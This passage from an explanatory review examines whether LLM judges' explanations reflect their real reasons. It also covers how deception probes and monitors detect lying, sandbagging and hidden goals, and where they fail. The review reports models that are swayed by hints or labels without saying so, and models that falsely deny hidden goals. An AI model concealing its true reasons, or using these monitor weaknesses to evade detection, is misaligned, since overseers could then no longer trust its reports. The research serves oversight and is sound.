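- Reveal-after: the judge decided with the flipped labels, then saw the original ones and could revise its verdict.

The judges were small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The table shows how many times out of 1,000 each one chose summary 1 when asked for a verdict and a brief explanation.

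| Judge | Blind | Truth | Flip | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| Mistral 7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr 7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

The judges split their choices almost evenly without labels, but with labels they strongly favoured one side and never called a tie, although the instructions allowed it.

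When the labels were flipped, all five judges still chose summary 1 at least 750 times, and for three of them the count didn't change at all. The table therefore does not show that the judges preferred whatever was labelled as an LLM's work, since that preference should have moved them to summary 2. The paper describes this result as anchoring in one place and as a correction in another. A simpler reading is that the presence of any labels pushed the judges towards summary 1, with the meaning of the labels adding a smaller effect for Gemma and Llama. It is unclear why, since the researchers say they randomised the order of the summaries.

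When the two summaries were identical, labels had almost no effect, and the judges called between 976 and 987 of the 1,000 pairs ties. This suggests that labels tip close decisions but seldom create a preference where there was none, although the paper does not specify which judging procedure was used for this test.

In the reveal-after condition, the judges changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts. No condition asked the judges to reconsider without new labels, so some of these changes may reflect a general readiness to revise after a correction.

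### What happened to the explanations

Tapwal and colleagues took cases where the verdict was the same with and without labels, and measured how much the explanation changed. They did not count how often explanations mentioned the labels. They converted each explanation into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and calculated the distance between the two embeddings as (1 − cos)/2, where cos is their cosine similarity. A distance of 0 means the embeddings point in the same direction, and 1 means they point in opposite directions.

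The average distance was between 0.75 and 0.81, which the researchers take as a sign of substantial rewriting. That is hard to believe, because embeddings with no similarity would score 0.5, so a score of 0.78 would mean that two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries were nearly opposite in meaning. The figure may instead be another measure the paper defines, the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold. Even a real change in wording would not prove a change in reasons, because small edits to a prompt often alter a model's phrasing.

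The study's tests of style are more informative. The researchers padded one summary with redundant text, or made its tone more assertive without changing the facts. They checked whether the explanations echoed the change, for example by treating padding as useful detail. Between 30% and 55% of explanations did so for padding, and between 48% and 67% did for an assertive tone. A reader of these explanations would think the judge had found merit in the summary.

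### Writing the evidence before the verdict

In one of two remedies they tried, the researchers told the judges to assess accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. This made the judges more susceptible to padding, and 48% to 70% of their explanations now echoed the padding. A list of criteria may give a judge more categories in which to praise a longer summary.

The printed instructions for this remedy also still have the judge give its verdict before its explanation. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) warns against this order because the model then writes reasons to justify a score it has already given.

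The other remedy, Proof-Before-Preference, has three stages:

1. The judge writes notes on each criterion and quotes the passages that support them. It cannot edit these notes later.
2. It scores both summaries using only the notes.
3. It adds up the scores and gives a verdict.

With this procedure, judges rated 816 to 937 of the 1,000 pairs as ties, and each judge's number barely changed across the blind, truth, flip and placebo conditions. They revised only 5% to 22% of their verdicts after seeing the original labels, and only 15% to 26% of explanations echoed the padding.

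A judge that called every pair a tie would also be unaffected by labels, so the procedure needs a test on pairs where one summary is clearly better. The paper doesn't say whether its comparisons with older programs used the procedure. Resistance to labels also doesn't prove that the notes determine the verdict. Researchers could check this by altering a note and seeing whether the scores change.

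### Where the test came from, and how newer models do

In some early tests of faithfulness, which Jacovi and Goldberg reviewed in 2020, researchers deleted the words an explanation called important and checked whether the model's decision changed. Turpin and colleagues (2023) applied a related idea to chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, and found that models were swayed by these features without mentioning them. Chen and colleagues (2025) put six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

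Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models and found much more variation. ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged 39.7% of the hints that changed its answer, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale acknowledged 89.9%.

These rates depend on what counts as acknowledgment. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) compared three ways of classifying the same responses, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints that appealed to someone's opinion, the gap reached 43.4 points. A model might write that a professor suggested B and then argue for B on other grounds. One method counts any mention of the professor as acknowledgment, while another requires the model to give the suggestion as a reason for its answer.

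How often models appear to disclose a hint also depends on which text the researchers read. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases where a hint had influenced the answer. In 55.4% of them, the model referred to the hint in its reasoning but left it out of its visible answer. The reverse happened in 0.5%. An overseer who sees only the final explanation would miss most of these disclosures.

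*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. It measured how often each model gave the answer suggested by a hint without acknowledging the hint, then subtracted how often the model chose the same answer with no hint. When the hint stated an answer outright, the difference ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b to 38 for GPT-5.5.

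For most models, the excess fell close to zero when the model had to calculate the answer from the hint. A model that can't do the calculation without writing it out has to reveal that it used the hint. Claude Opus 4.8 often followed these harder hints but nearly always disclosed them. Some models may have ignored the harder hints because they couldn't solve them, and the experiment can't distinguish this from reluctance to use a hint openly.

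This is encouraging for monitoring agents on difficult tasks, but it offers little protection against shortcuts in judges, because a judge can use a date, a label or the length of an answer without calculating anything.

### Does leaving out a cue make an explanation unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the cue test confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A model's answer depends on a huge number of internal calculations, and any readable account must omit most of them. Reasoning that leaves out a hint may still describe other steps that mattered.

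They first ran the usual test on three small models, and in every setting at least 80% of the explanations failed it. They then examined the failures in four other ways.

The simplest test was to replace the whole chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changed, the text must have contributed to the original answer. The answer changed in more than 20% of the failures in many settings, and in 60% for one model and type of hint. A related method made the model unlearn individual reasoning steps. For Llama 3.2 3B, at least half of the explanations the method could assess contained a step that changed the answer when unlearned.

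The researchers also sampled many explanations for the same question and estimated the chance that at least one of k would mention the hint. If c of n samples mention it, the estimate for one question is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. With a hint from a "Stanford professor", the average for Gemma 3 4B reached almost 90% with 16 samples. Zaman and Srivastava take this as evidence that the model often uses the hint and merely omits it from some accounts.

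That is weak support for relying on any single explanation. If a model mentioned the hint in 13.4% of its explanations, independently each time, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would be 1 − 0.866¹⁶, or 90%, but an overseer who read only one explanation would miss the hint about six times in seven. For two less conspicuous hints, extra samples made little difference in the small models. The researchers say this counts against the idea that they are just picking out lucky samples, but a model that almost never mentions a hint would produce the same result.

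Their best evidence separates two routes from hint to answer. Suppose a model gives the hinted answer a probability of 10% when it has the original question and its original reasoning. The researchers make two changes, one at a time:

- They add the hint but keep the original reasoning. If the probability rises to 30%, the hint has a direct effect of 20 points.
- They remove the hint but insert the reasoning the model wrote when it saw the hint. If the probability rises to 35%, the hint has an indirect effect of 25 points through the reasoning.

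These numbers are invented. The measured indirect effects with the professor hint were reliably above zero for all three small models, even though the inserted reasoning never acknowledged the hint. Such reasoning therefore influenced the models' answers and was not just added after they had settled on one.

The model that checked whether explanations acknowledged the hint had only 36% precision and 31% recall, so some explanations classed as failures may have acknowledged it. The researchers repeated the first two tests on explanations that contained no hint words and reached the same conclusions.

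Zaman and Srivastava are right that an omitted cue does not make the rest of an explanation false. But reasoning can influence an answer and still mislead its reader. A hint might lead a model to build a one-sided argument for B, and that argument might then lead it to choose B. A reader would not know that the argument would have favoured C under a different hint. This fits Jacovi and Goldberg's view of faithfulness as a matter of degree.

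The evidence on indirect effects also applies only to text a model writes before its answer. The GPT-4o judge in the worked example gave its verdict first, so its explanation could not have influenced the verdict.

### What the cue test can establish

If changing only the cue changes the verdict, the cue influenced the verdict. A reader could not learn this from an explanation that omits the cue, so explanations cannot be trusted to reveal that particular influence.

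These results don't show that the stated reasons had no influence. In the worked example, GPT-4o gave the same verdict under both sets of dates on between 14 and 70 pairs, and its stated reasons may have determined many of those verdicts. Even on the other pairs, the date may have changed the verdict only because the decision was already close.

Passing the test is also limited evidence. A judge that ignores dates may still respond to length or tone, and researchers can test only the cues they think of. A judge may also mention a cue that it didn't use.

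Other tests examine the stated reasons more directly. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit an input to change their own prediction, then checked whether the prediction changed. The success rate rose 12 points with each doubling in model size. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behavior on related inputs. By this standard, reasoning written before the answer has no clear advantage. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that explanations written after the answer helped AI observers slightly more on average.

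### Correct explanations and the next case

An unfaithful explanation can still be correct. The monitor that reacted to the word "password", for example, described the real leak. Checking such an explanation against the facts shows that the monitor can find the violation when it has to explain a flag, but not that the violation will trigger a flag next time.

In the earlier study of seven judges, those that named planted errors more often did not reliably keep more of their accuracy when the test changed. One possible reason is that some of their correct explanations had no influence on their verdicts.

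A developer could test whether a monitor's stated reasons drove its verdicts by editing cases that it flagged and explained correctly. Suppose the developer takes 95 such cases and removes only the violation from each. If the monitor still flags 40, the violation was not necessary for those 40 verdicts, however accurately the monitor described it. The developer then restores the violations and removes suspected shortcuts, such as the word "password". If a flag disappears, the monitor has missed a real violation.

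## Probes that detect deception by reading something else

A probe turns a model's internal activations into a score, with no stated reasons that an auditor could check. The closest thing to an explanation is the feature that raises the score. Researchers can identify that feature only by testing, much as they swapped dates and labels to test LLM judges.

### How a linear probe works

When a language model processes text, each of its layers represents each token (a word or part of one) as a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers collect activations from responses they have labelled honest or deceptive, and often average them over the tokens of each response. The simplest probe in *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) subtracts the average for honest responses from the average for deceptive ones to get a direction, w. To score a new response with activations h, the probe multiplies each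 number in w by the matching number in h and adds up the products, written w · h. If the score exceeds a threshold, the probe flags the response. Many studies instead find w by logistic regression, which looks for the weights that best separate the labelled examples, but they calculate the score the same way.

Suppose the activations contained only two numbers, one that rises when the model lies and one that rises when its tone is formal. Suppose also that the lies in the training data happened to be more formal.

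| Response | Lying | Formality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average lie in training | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Average honest response in training | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| New honest response, formal | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| New lie, casual | 2 | 1 | 4 |

Subtracting the averages gives w = (1, 2), so formality counts twice as much as lying. With a threshold of 5.5, halfway between the two training averages, the probe uses formality as a shortcut, flagging the honest formal response and passing the casual lie. Real activations have thousands of numbers, none labeled "formality" or "lying", so nobody can spot the problem by looking at w.

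Researchers usually report a probe's AUC (also written AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive response scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. If three deceptive responses score 9, 6 and 4 and three honest ones score 7, 3 and 2, the deceptive response scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.78. Random guessing gives 0.5, and anything lower means honest responses tend to score higher.

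AUC does not depend on a threshold, but a working monitor needs one, so a probe with a high AUC can still miss many cases in use. A probe in *AgentDecept* (2026) had an AUC of 0.979 for detecting falsification by AI agents. It caught 56.8% of cases at a threshold that raised false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when the false alarm rate was 1%.

### A probe for each kind of deception

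Many deception probes learn from instruction pairs, a method that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) used. They gave a model the same factual statement as its reply twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. The probe learns to tell the two sets of activations apart. Because the statement is the same both times, the probe cannot use its content, but it can use any difference between the two instructions.

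Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, examined such a probe on Gemma 2 9B and found that it flagged a lot of harmless fiction. It also flagged a truthful answer the model gave while playing a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company's reputation. An airline executive had asked whether Boeing knew about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes. The researchers suggest that the probe may respond to the model telling the truth when its role calls for a lie. On one set of questions from MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to lie, the probe's AUC was 0.374, worse than guessing.

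They then wrote instruction pairs for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, evasion and concealment, along with many rewordings of the general instruction. Across ten datasets, the results were:

| Probe | Average AUC | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction pair | 0.689 | |
| Best single probe for all datasets | 0.721 | 0.032 |
| Best-matched probe for each dataset | 0.797 | 0.108 |

The last row is an upper bound, because the researchers chose each matched probe by its results on the same dataset. The choice was not just luck, since the best probe on half of a dataset also came first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. The researchers also made test data for each of the 16 types. The probe for the matching type beat the original in 12 cases but ranked in the top three in only eight. Knowing the type of deception in advance therefore helps, but less reliably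 than the 0.108 suggests.

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, training facts, layers and selections of tokens to find out which choice matters most. The choice of instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variance in AUC, and none of the other three choices accounted for more than 3%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair accounted for 71.0%. The researchers conclude that these probes capture the intent to deceive. The result shows that the instructions matter far more than the facts, but a new instruction also changes the model's role, its tone and whether a true statement complies with the instruction, and the probes could be detecting any of these instead.

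### Harmless requests in a harmful format

Probes for malicious requests have similar problems. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new requests from the same datasets, but they caught only between 0% and 43% of the harmful requests in two other collections, HarmBench and AdvBench. A badly placed threshold can't be the whole explanation, because one probe, on Gemma 3 27B, flagged 10% of the harmless requests in a new dataset and none of the harmful ones in HarmBench.

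The researchers first tried a cruder classifier that only counts words and short phrases. It mostly scored above 95% on the original datasets, so a detector could pass that test without representing harm. This does not prove that the probes worked the same way. A test with altered requests gives better evidence.

GPT-4o replaced the harmful part of each request and kept the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe on Llama 3.1 8B still flagged 79% of the harmless versions of AdvBench requests. When GPT-4o reworded these harmless requests, the share fell to 4%. The probe had responded mainly to the phrasing of the requests. The probes also responded to alarming words, flagging 40% to 80% of innocent questions such as how to kill a Python process.

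A comparable test for deception probes is to run them on honest text that looks deceptive. *Position* (2026), a paper on standards of evidence in misalignment research, tried two published probes on sarcasm, games with "wrong answers only", the speech of a medieval peasant, and deceptive lines that the model was only translating or reciting. Both often raised false alarms.

### Separating truth from obedience

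If probes track the wrong feature because it goes along with deception in the training data, breaking that link should help. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested this with features that usually accompany truth. One is compliance, since true answers in ordinary training data usually also follow the instructions.

In the compliance test, a model received a question such as "What is 7+6?" and an instruction to answer in square brackets. The supplied answers were "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong brackets, and "[11]", which is wrong but in the right ones. Eight of the nine earlier probes tested had AUCs between 0.03 and 0.39, so they tended to rate the false answer that followed the instruction as more truthful than the true answer that didn't. The ninth had an AUC of 0.956 on this test but 0.000 on another, in which the model played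 a character with a false belief.

Their own probe learned from simple true and false facts, as an earlier one had, and also from questions where the instructions demanded the wrong answer. In those examples, only an answer that broke the instructions could be true. The new probe scored 1.000 on the compliance test, which is unsurprising given its training. A better test used replies from models playing 15 characters, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician. The researchers placed the character's false reply and an ordinary true reply after the same character instructions, and measured how well each probe separated them. These are some of the results for Llama 3.3 70B:

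| What the probe learned from | AUC, compliance | AUC, characters |
|---|---|---|
| Facts, including instructions to answer wrongly | 1.000 | 0.976 |
| Facts only | 0.105 | 0.885 |
| Large set of paired honest and dishonest replies | 0.032 | 0.901 |
| Honest and dishonest instruction pairs | 0.170 | 0.438 |
| The model's answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.141 | 0.328 |

The first two rows are close to a controlled comparison, although the new probe was also trained on one extra topic. They are good evidence that removing a false cue can improve performance on new data. But the gain might be smaller on other kinds of lie, because the truth conflicts with the instructions in both the character test and the added training examples.

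Among the nine earlier probes, those that did better on the compliance test did not tend to do better on the characters (rank correlation −0.18), but nearly all of them failed the compliance test, which leaves little to compare. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three of the researchers' tests for false cues almost perfectly but scored 0.171 on the characters. Von Klinski and colleagues infer that other misleading features remain to be found.

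The right feature also depends on the monitor's purpose. Von Klinski and colleagues label a character's false claims as lies because such claims mislead users just as much, but *Position* labels the medieval peasant's errors honest because the peasant doesn't intend to deceive. A probe that passes one test may fail the other.

### Restricting what a probe can use

Some researchers try to limit a probe to features likely to carry over to new data. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, had Llama 3.2 3B answer ten questions as eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower. They averaged the activations for each character and found the principal components, the directions along which these averages varied most. They kept the first three components, so each new response was represented by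 three numbers instead of thousands, which gave a probe less room to learn the quirks of its training data.

They did the same for sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear, and tested the probes on five datasets for each behaviour. Performance improved on most combinations of training and test dataset, though it sometimes fell when the probes were trained and tested on the same dataset. The test sets had only 22 to 201 responses, so the individual results are imprecise.

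The method did not scale up well. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) rebuilt it for Llama 3.3 70B, where the three-number probe averaged an AUC of 0.639 on datasets it had not trained on, compared with 0.732 for an ordinary probe. A simpler use of the characters worked much better on Llama. The researchers added ten roles, including some that pretend not to know things, and subtracted the average honest character from the average deceptive one. The resulting direction averaged 0.916, but on Qwen2.5 72B it did worse than the ordinary probe (0.453 against 0.559).

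In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) chose a probe's features by what the features seemed to mean. They trained the probe on Llama 3.1 8B's activations from role-playing scenarios and tested it on detecting deception in three other datasets. To choose the features, they took the first 100 principal components of the training activations and had a language model describe each one from its highest- and lowest-scoring examples. The language model then rated how well each component was likely to generalize, and the researchers kept the 19 with the top rating.

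| Test dataset | All activations | 19 components chosen by description | Components chosen with test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| False reports about insider trading | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Deliberate underperformance | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

The descriptions closed 78% of the gap to the last column on the first dataset and 25% on the second. On the third, the ordinary probe already scored 0.874, which left little to gain. The components that mattered most to a probe on the training data transferred no better than the full set of activations. That is consistent with the probe having relied on surface features, but the descriptions are only a language model's summaries of example texts, and the researchers did not remove the chosen components from the model to check what they do.

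### When a lie and an honest answer use the same words

Al Zami and colleagues looked more closely at one dataset, in which models deny knowing answers that they have shown they know. A direction built only from the ten new roles had a balanced accuracy of 0.910 there. It flagged 88% of the lies, but also 95% of the honest denials. The overall score barely reflected this because only 135 of the 2,000 honest answers were denials, so flagging nearly all of them raised the false alarm rate to only about 6%.

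The researchers then kept only the 78 lies and 112 honest replies that consisted of the sentence "I do not know the answer." The main directions built from characters had AUCs of about 0.72, within the range for random directions, which reached 0.733. Random directions could do so well partly because the lies and the honest replies answered different questions.

They built another direction to track knowledge, using 60 questions the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, all followed by the same denials. This knowledge direction scored 0.793 on the identical sentences. It also beat random directions on Mistral and narrowly on Qwen, but not on Gemma, where there were only 34 lies.

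Yet across five deception datasets on Llama, the knowledge direction averaged 0.825, compared with 0.899 for the best character direction. There is stronger evidence that the knowledge direction tracks knowledge, but it probably did worse overall because many lies don't involve pretending not to know something. Natarajan and colleagues also found that a feature can suit one type of lie and be of little use for another.

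### Why transfer does not identify the feature

A probe can work on new data without tracking deception, because the new data may contain the same shortcut as the training data. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history (AUC 1.000). All the lies came from the same prompt template, and *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template.

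Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, made the problem exact with a game. A model knows a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. If t is the true bit and a is the answer the game requires, then

- with an ally, a = t
- with a rival, a = 1 − t.

In conversations with allies, the labels for the truth (t) and the required answer (a) are the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations is the same whichever one the researcher wants to detect. In conversations with rivals, the labels are opposite, so the probe's AUC for t is exactly 1 minus its AUC for a. On a version of Gemma 2 9B trained to play the game with reinforcement learning, such a probe had an AUC with rivals of 0.006 for the truth and therefore 0.994 for the required answer. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUC of 1.000 for the truth, although it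 also had about twice as many training examples.

In another experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, two probes were each 100% accurate on new conversations with allies. With rivals, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986. No number of extra tests with allies would have revealed this difference. A new dataset can rule out a candidate feature only if it contains cases where that feature doesn't match the truth.

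Even if a probe transfers widely across real deception datasets, that doesn't establish which feature it detects. Al Zami and colleagues built one direction from sycophantic and blunt characters, none of them deceptive. It had the highest average AUC of all their detectors on Llama, 0.936, when the dataset of false denials was excluded.

Transfer can also improve for reasons unrelated to the meaning of the labels. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added a short instruction asking the model to classify each request, then read the activations. They always tested the probe on a dataset it had not seen. On Llama 3.1 8B, asking for "malicious" or "benign" raised the average AUC by 3.8 points, and asking for a meaningless "A" or "B" raised it by 3.6. They do not claim that their probe tracks harmfulness.

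A direction that detects lies across many domains also need not help produce them. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found a direction that separated true from false across many domains. Pushing a model's activations along it made the model slightly worse at favouring correct answers, while pushing along most domain-specific directions made it slightly better. This matters less for monitoring than for changing a model's behaviour, because a detector can use a reliable sign of lying even if that sign doesn't cause the lying.

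### Training on many kinds of falsehood

Ying and colleagues also found that probes trained on one kind of truth, such as facts or logic, scored only about 0.55 when a model lied to agree with its user. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on each. When training data is varied, any single false cue is less likely to match all the labels.

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) took this much further with 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of data. Half of the transcripts contain a statement that the model should know to be false. The researchers controlled for length and number of messages so probes could not use either as a cue. On two benchmarks of AI agents that sometimes pursue a task nobody requested, their best probes had AUCs of 0.987 and 0.980, while the strongest language models that monitored the agents' actions scored 0.977 and 0.976. Despite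 the small differences in AUC, at a 1% false alarm rate the best probe on the largest Qwen model caught at least 25 percentage points more of the bad steps than a monitor using the language model Kimi K3. Detection on the first benchmark kept improving as the researchers added training data.

In another test, two specially trained models denied having the same hidden goal in identical words, which was a lie for one and true for the other. A probe told the denials apart with an AUC of 0.995. Wording cannot explain this, though some other difference between the two models might. To avoid that objection, probes were also tested within single models, where they had to separate a model's false denials of its own goal from its true denials of other goals. The AUC was above 0.90 for five of eight models. The lowest was 0.63, for a model that may not have represented the goal as its own when asked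 about it.

Some of these probes are small neural networks that combine many layers and tokens, so they have no single direction to examine. False alarms are also still a problem. After each step, the researchers added a question about the agent's conduct and read the activations at the reply. On the benchmark with longer transcripts, this question had to mention a hidden side task because vaguer questions caused false alarms, so a developer would need some idea of what kind of misbehaviour to expect.

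## Classifiers trained to rely on the right evidence

Researchers usually find out which feature a probe uses only after training it, but developers can try to choose the feature in advance. In explanation-guided learning, people mark the evidence that should decide each case, and training penalises a classifier for relying on anything else. If this works, the classifier should stay accurate when a shortcut no longer predicts the right verdict.

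*Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) gives a medical example of why a classifier's evidence matters. A model that predicted which pneumonia patients would return to hospital had learned that asthma lowered the risk. Patients with asthma did return less often in its training records, because they had received better care. But asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so a hospital that used the model to set priorities would have put those patients at risk.

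### Adding reasons to the loss

Training adjusts a classifier to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. Explanation-guided learning adds a second term:

total loss = task loss + λ × explanation loss

The explanation loss measures the gap between the evidence the classifier seems to use and the evidence people marked. The weight λ sets how heavily that gap counts.

Ross and colleagues introduced a version of this loss that uses gradients. For each input d, such as a pixel, the gradient g_d is how much the classifier's output changes when the input changes slightly. People set A_d to 1 if the input is irrelevant and to 0 otherwise. The explanation loss for one case is the sum over all inputs of

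(A_d × g_d)².

Suppose a classifier of handwritten digits has a gradient of 0.5 for the digit's strokes and 2 for a grey square in the corner, and people have marked the square as irrelevant. The strokes contribute (0 × 0.5)² = 0 and the square contributes (1 × 2)² = 4. If λ is 0.1, the penalty adds 0.4 to the loss. The classifier can avoid the penalty by ignoring the square, but then it must learn the strokes to keep its task loss low.

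The researchers ran a full-scale version of this test. Their network was 96% accurate on ordinary pictures of digits. They then added a grey square to a corner of every picture. The shade of the square indicated the digit during training but was random in the test. The network reached 99.6% accuracy in training but only 55% in the test. When the researchers penalised it for using the squares, its test accuracy returned to its level on ordinary pictures.

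They knew what the shortcut was and could mark it in every picture. But marking fewer examples may be enough. In a simpler test, where two rules fitted the data equally well, 50 marked examples switched the network from one rule to the other, as long as every training batch included some of them.

Ross and colleagues also propose a method for cases where nobody knows the shortcut. They train a series of classifiers, penalising each one for using the inputs that mattered most to the earlier ones, and an expert picks the one that relies on the most sensible evidence. On the digits with grey squares, the first new classifier in the series recovered normal accuracy.

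Choosing λ is difficult if the validation data contain the same shortcut, because the classifier that uses the shortcut will get the best score. Ross and colleagues suggest raising λ until the two terms of the loss are about equal. If λ is much higher than that, the classifier learns nothing useful.

### Three planted shortcuts

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested explanation-guided learning on several kinds of shortcut. They pasted pictures of clothing onto photographic backgrounds and trained classifiers to recognise the ten types of garment. The outline of the garment served as the right evidence. Each set of pictures had one of three shortcuts:

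- a coloured square in the upper-left corner
- a type of background that went with the type of garment
- a colour tint over the whole picture.

The shortcut matched the garment in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training pictures. A further set had no shortcut.

The researchers compared four additions to the ordinary loss. All four use the garment's outline, but in different ways.

| Objective | What it adds to training |
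|---|---|
| Sufficiency | A copy of each picture that shows only the garment, which the classifier must also get right |
| Uncertainty | A copy with the garment covered, for which the classifier should rate all ten types equally likely |
| Invariance | A penalty for gradients outside the garment |
| Alignment | A penalty when the map of gradients differs from the garment's outline |

Sufficiency and uncertainty change the pictures the classifier learns from, while invariance and alignment act on its explanation. Dembinsky and colleagues also tried all four together.

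They tested each classifier on 5,000 pictures where the shortcut was as reliable as in training and 5,000 where it was random. A classifier that used only a shortcut that was right 95% of the time would score 95% on the first test and 10% on the second, while one that used only the garment should score about the same on both. Classifiers trained in the ordinary way fell between these extremes. As the shortcut became more reliable, their accuracy rose on the first test and fell on the second, most sharply for the squares and tints.

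On the test with random shortcuts, training on altered pictures raised accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points on average, while penalising explanations raised it by at most 1.6 points. Sufficiency was the most effective single objective, and uncertainty rarely helped.

The gains came mainly where the classifier had learned a strong shortcut that training could remove. They were small when the shortcut was weak, and there was no notable improvement when there was no shortcut. Showing only the garment removes a square in the corner or a telltale background, but it can't cleanly remove a tint, which also covers the garment. The gains with tints were smaller and less consistent.

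Many of the classifiers that improved on the test with a random shortcut stayed level or got worse on the test where the shortcut still worked. Combining all four objectives often hurt performance especially badly on that second test. Like the original test of monitors A and B, it can favour the less robust classifier.

These gains are somewhat optimistic. For each setting, the researchers chose the λ that gave the best accuracy on the pictures with random shortcuts, then reported the gain on the same pictures. A developer who doesn't know the shortcut has no such pictures for choosing λ. This choice probably inflated the gains only slightly, though, because the same procedure found no noteworthy gain on pictures without a shortcut.

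### Better-looking explanations

Dembinsky and colleagues also checked what the classifiers relied on by showing them the garment alone and the shortcut alone. They subtracted accuracy on the shortcut from accuracy on the garment, so a positive number means the classifier does better with the garment. Sufficiency gave the most reliable shift towards the garment, again mainly for squares and strong backgrounds.

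The researchers also measured how much of each explanation's total weight fell on the garment. Invariance and alignment increased this share by up to 14 percentage points on average, far more than sufficiency did, even though they did less to change the classifiers' behaviour.

Some of the improvement was also specific to the type of explanation used in training. It carried over well to other gradient-based explanations but was weaker for methods that cover parts of the picture and measure how the output changes.

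To test whether explanations were faithful, the researchers removed pixels in order of supposed importance. If an explanation is faithful, removing the top-ranked pixels should soon change the classifier's answer, and removing the bottom-ranked ones should not. By this measure, classifiers that behaved better did not reliably have more faithful explanations. With a 95% background shortcut, sufficiency improved accuracy on the randomised test and increased reliance on the garment, but the faithfulness score fell for all six explanation methods.

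The researchers saw a similar result when they combined all four objectives to remove a 95% square. The classifier relied more on the garment and became more accurate when the square was random. Its explanations also moved to the garment, but they became less faithful. Dembinsky and colleagues think the explanations moved further than the behaviour did, which hid the classifier's remaining sensitivity to other parts of the picture.

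The study used artificial pictures and only one type of explanation in training, so other combinations may work better. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) reports more positive results. Its own method of learning from given reasons beat both a gradient penalty and training without reasons on each of three datasets with strong misleading features.

### How a text classifier can satisfy the penalty

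Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, showed how a classifier can improve its explanations without changing what it relies on. They trained classifiers to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and penalised them when their explanations did not highlight the marked words. They then examined the classifiers with explanation methods not used in training.

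The table shows averages over 15 training runs. The first two columns of numbers give the AUC for ranking marked words above unmarked ones. The others give F1 scores on the original type of review (SST-2) and on reviews from three other sources.

| Training | AUC, method used in training | AUC, separate method | SST-2 | Movies | IMDB | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | | 57.5 | 94.4 | 91.0 | 91.2 | 83.9 |
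| Mild penalty on top-layer attention | 35.6 → 78.6 | 57.8 | 94.3 | 93.1 | 91.9 | 84.1 |
| Strict penalty on attention in all layers | 27.9 → 89.1 | 81.3 | 91.1 | 89.6 | 89.2 | 81.4 |

Attention is the mechanism by which a language model weighs one word when processing another. In the second row, the explanation taken from attention in the top layer improved greatly, and accuracy on new sources improved slightly. But the separate method showed almost no change in how much the classifier relied on the marked words, so the gain in accuracy does not show that relying on them made it more robust. The classifier had reduced the penalty by changing its attention in the top layer, where the penalty applied, and still used other words in the layers below.

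A strict penalty on attention across all layers was harder to evade. The separate method confirmed that classifiers trained with this penalty relied much more on the marked words, but they were less accurate on every source. With another explanation method based on gradients, the strict penalty lowered the score on Movies to 75.8.

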